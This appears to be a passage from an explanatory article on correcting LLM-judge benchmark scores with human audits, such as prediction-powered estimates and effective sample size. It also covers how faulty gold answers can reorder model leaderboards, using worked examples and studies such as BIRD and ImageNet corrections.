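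Suppose the auditor of the invented test had drawn 200 answers at random, without looking at the marks, and the checkers had judged 77.5% of them right. Suppose also that the grader had marked 73% of the sample right. It marked only 70% of the whole test right, so the sample was probably a little too favourable. With λ = 1, the estimate is 77.5 + (70 − 73) = 74.5%. With λ = 0, the grader's marks have no effect and the estimate stays at 77.5%. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader is biased. A good choice of λ makes the estimate more precise.

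The best λ is the share of right answers among those marked right minus the share among those marked wrong. If the checkers approved 143 of the 146 sampled answers marked right and 12 of the 54 marked wrong, λ is about 0.76 and the estimate is 75.2%. The stratified correction gives the same result from this sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two approaches are equally precise in large samples when every mark is either right or wrong. A test maker who wants only a model's accuracy can therefore use the simpler stratified calculation. The general method is more useful for partial credit or ratings.

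Both methods are more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula when the audited answers are a random sample from the same test. Chen and colleagues tested them on people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies, using human labels for 10% of the data. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with the best λ and 76 to 96 points wide with the formula. The graders were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and the difference in width would be smaller with a better grader. A more precise estimate can still be wrong when the grader is very poor. On Fiedler's biology questions, prediction-powered inference with separate samples for the two models correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

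Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how much the automatic marks add:

effective sample = m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)).

Here m is the number of checked answers, N is the total, and ρ is the correlation between the grader's marks and the checkers' verdicts. In the invented example ρ² is about 0.67, so 200 checks combined with the grader's marks give about as precise an estimate as 430 checks alone. Arawjo found in simulations that the gain becomes worthwhile at a ρ² of about 0.4, and that a grader with a ρ² below 0.2 is not worth using.

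Arawjo recommends checking at least 30 answers per model. This is enough for the method to work but not for a precise result. If 30 answers marked right all prove to be right, about one in ten of the other answers marked right could still be wrong. A correction is still needed even when the grader agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, results from a grader with a kappa of 0.81 showed a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

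Arawjo recommends reporting the grader's exact version and prompt, how the checked answers were chosen, and the effective sample size. The audit must exclude any answers used to improve the grader's prompt, because the grader will do unusually well on them. Fiedler also recommends stating whether a score is raw or corrected, and whether the models shared one set of error rates.

### When errors change a ranking

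If a grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for two models, the measured gap between them is, on average, the true gap multiplied by J. With the grader in the invented example, a true lead of 10 points would appear as about 8.6. The better model stays ahead on average, but a small lead becomes harder to distinguish from chance.

Errors in the gold answers can reverse the ranking of two models if they affect one model's score more than the other's. Suppose 50 of 1,000 gold answers are wrong, and one model has learned some of the same mistakes from the same source. Its answers are marked correct when they repeat those mistakes, so it can score higher than a more accurate model.

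| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to the 950 sound questions | 760 | 741 |
| Right answers to the 50 faulty questions, marked wrong | 40 | 25 |
| Wrong answers to the faulty questions that match the key | 0 | 25 |
| True number of right answers | 800 | 766 |
| Number marked right | 760 | 766 |

Model B appears to lead by six answers but is actually 34 behind. Correcting one question can change the gap between two systems by at most two answers, as *SALUS* (2026) notes, because one system may gain a mark while the other loses one. A one-point lead on a 1,000-question test is ten answers, so five faulty questions could erase it. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) likewise notes that in tests of word meanings, a few per cent of wrong labels can decide the order of systems within a point of each other.

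How much rankings change depends on how common the errors are and how close the models' scores are. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) corrected 100 questions from BIRD, a test of programs that write database queries, and reran 16 systems. Systems moved by up to nine places, and one rose from seventh to first as its score went from 62% to 81%. But experts found faults in over half the questions in an official subset of BIRD, whereas OpenAI estimates an error rate of about 3% for SimpleQA. With only 100 questions, each one is also worth a full percentage point, so ranks change easily.

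Other corrections hardly changed the order of the models. On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, Guo found that the stricter labels moved the ten best models by at most two places. Northcutt and colleagues found in 2021 that correcting two well-known image tests did not change the ranking of models, as *BigO(Bench)* (2025) recounts. The order changed only when they increased the share of mislabelled images. Smaller models then overtook larger ones, because the larger ones had learned more of the systematic errors in the training labels. A strong model could similarly gain an unfair advantage in a recall test if it has memorised the reference work's mistakes.

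### Correcting a total and correcting individual answers

In the invented audit, an estimated 60 of the 300 answers marked wrong are right, but the checkers found only 20 of them. Changing only the marks that the checkers overturned would raise the score to only 71.8%, because the other errors would remain. Fixing the gold answers behind these marks is still worthwhile because it also corrects every other model's marks on the same questions.

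A total can be accurate even when the recorded causes of error are wrong. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, classed an answer as a reasoning failure if a model was wrong both with and without the relevant policy text. In an early version, 5.5% of answers were classed this way. Many of these were correct answers that the exact-match rule had rejected because their wording differed from the key, such as "the entire limb" for "entire_limb". The share fell to 2.4% after the test makers gave such questions a list of options and made other changes. Some of the fall may be because the options made the questions easier.

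Causes are also harder to count precisely, because each one accounts for only part of a small sample. If the checkers traced 12 of the 20 overturned marks to faulty gold answers, the best estimate would be that faulty gold answers account for 36 of all 300 answers marked wrong, with a 95% interval of about 17 to 55. For the 80 answers that the checkers confirmed as wrong, the audit shows that the model failed to give the fact, but it usually doesn't show where the wrong answer came from.
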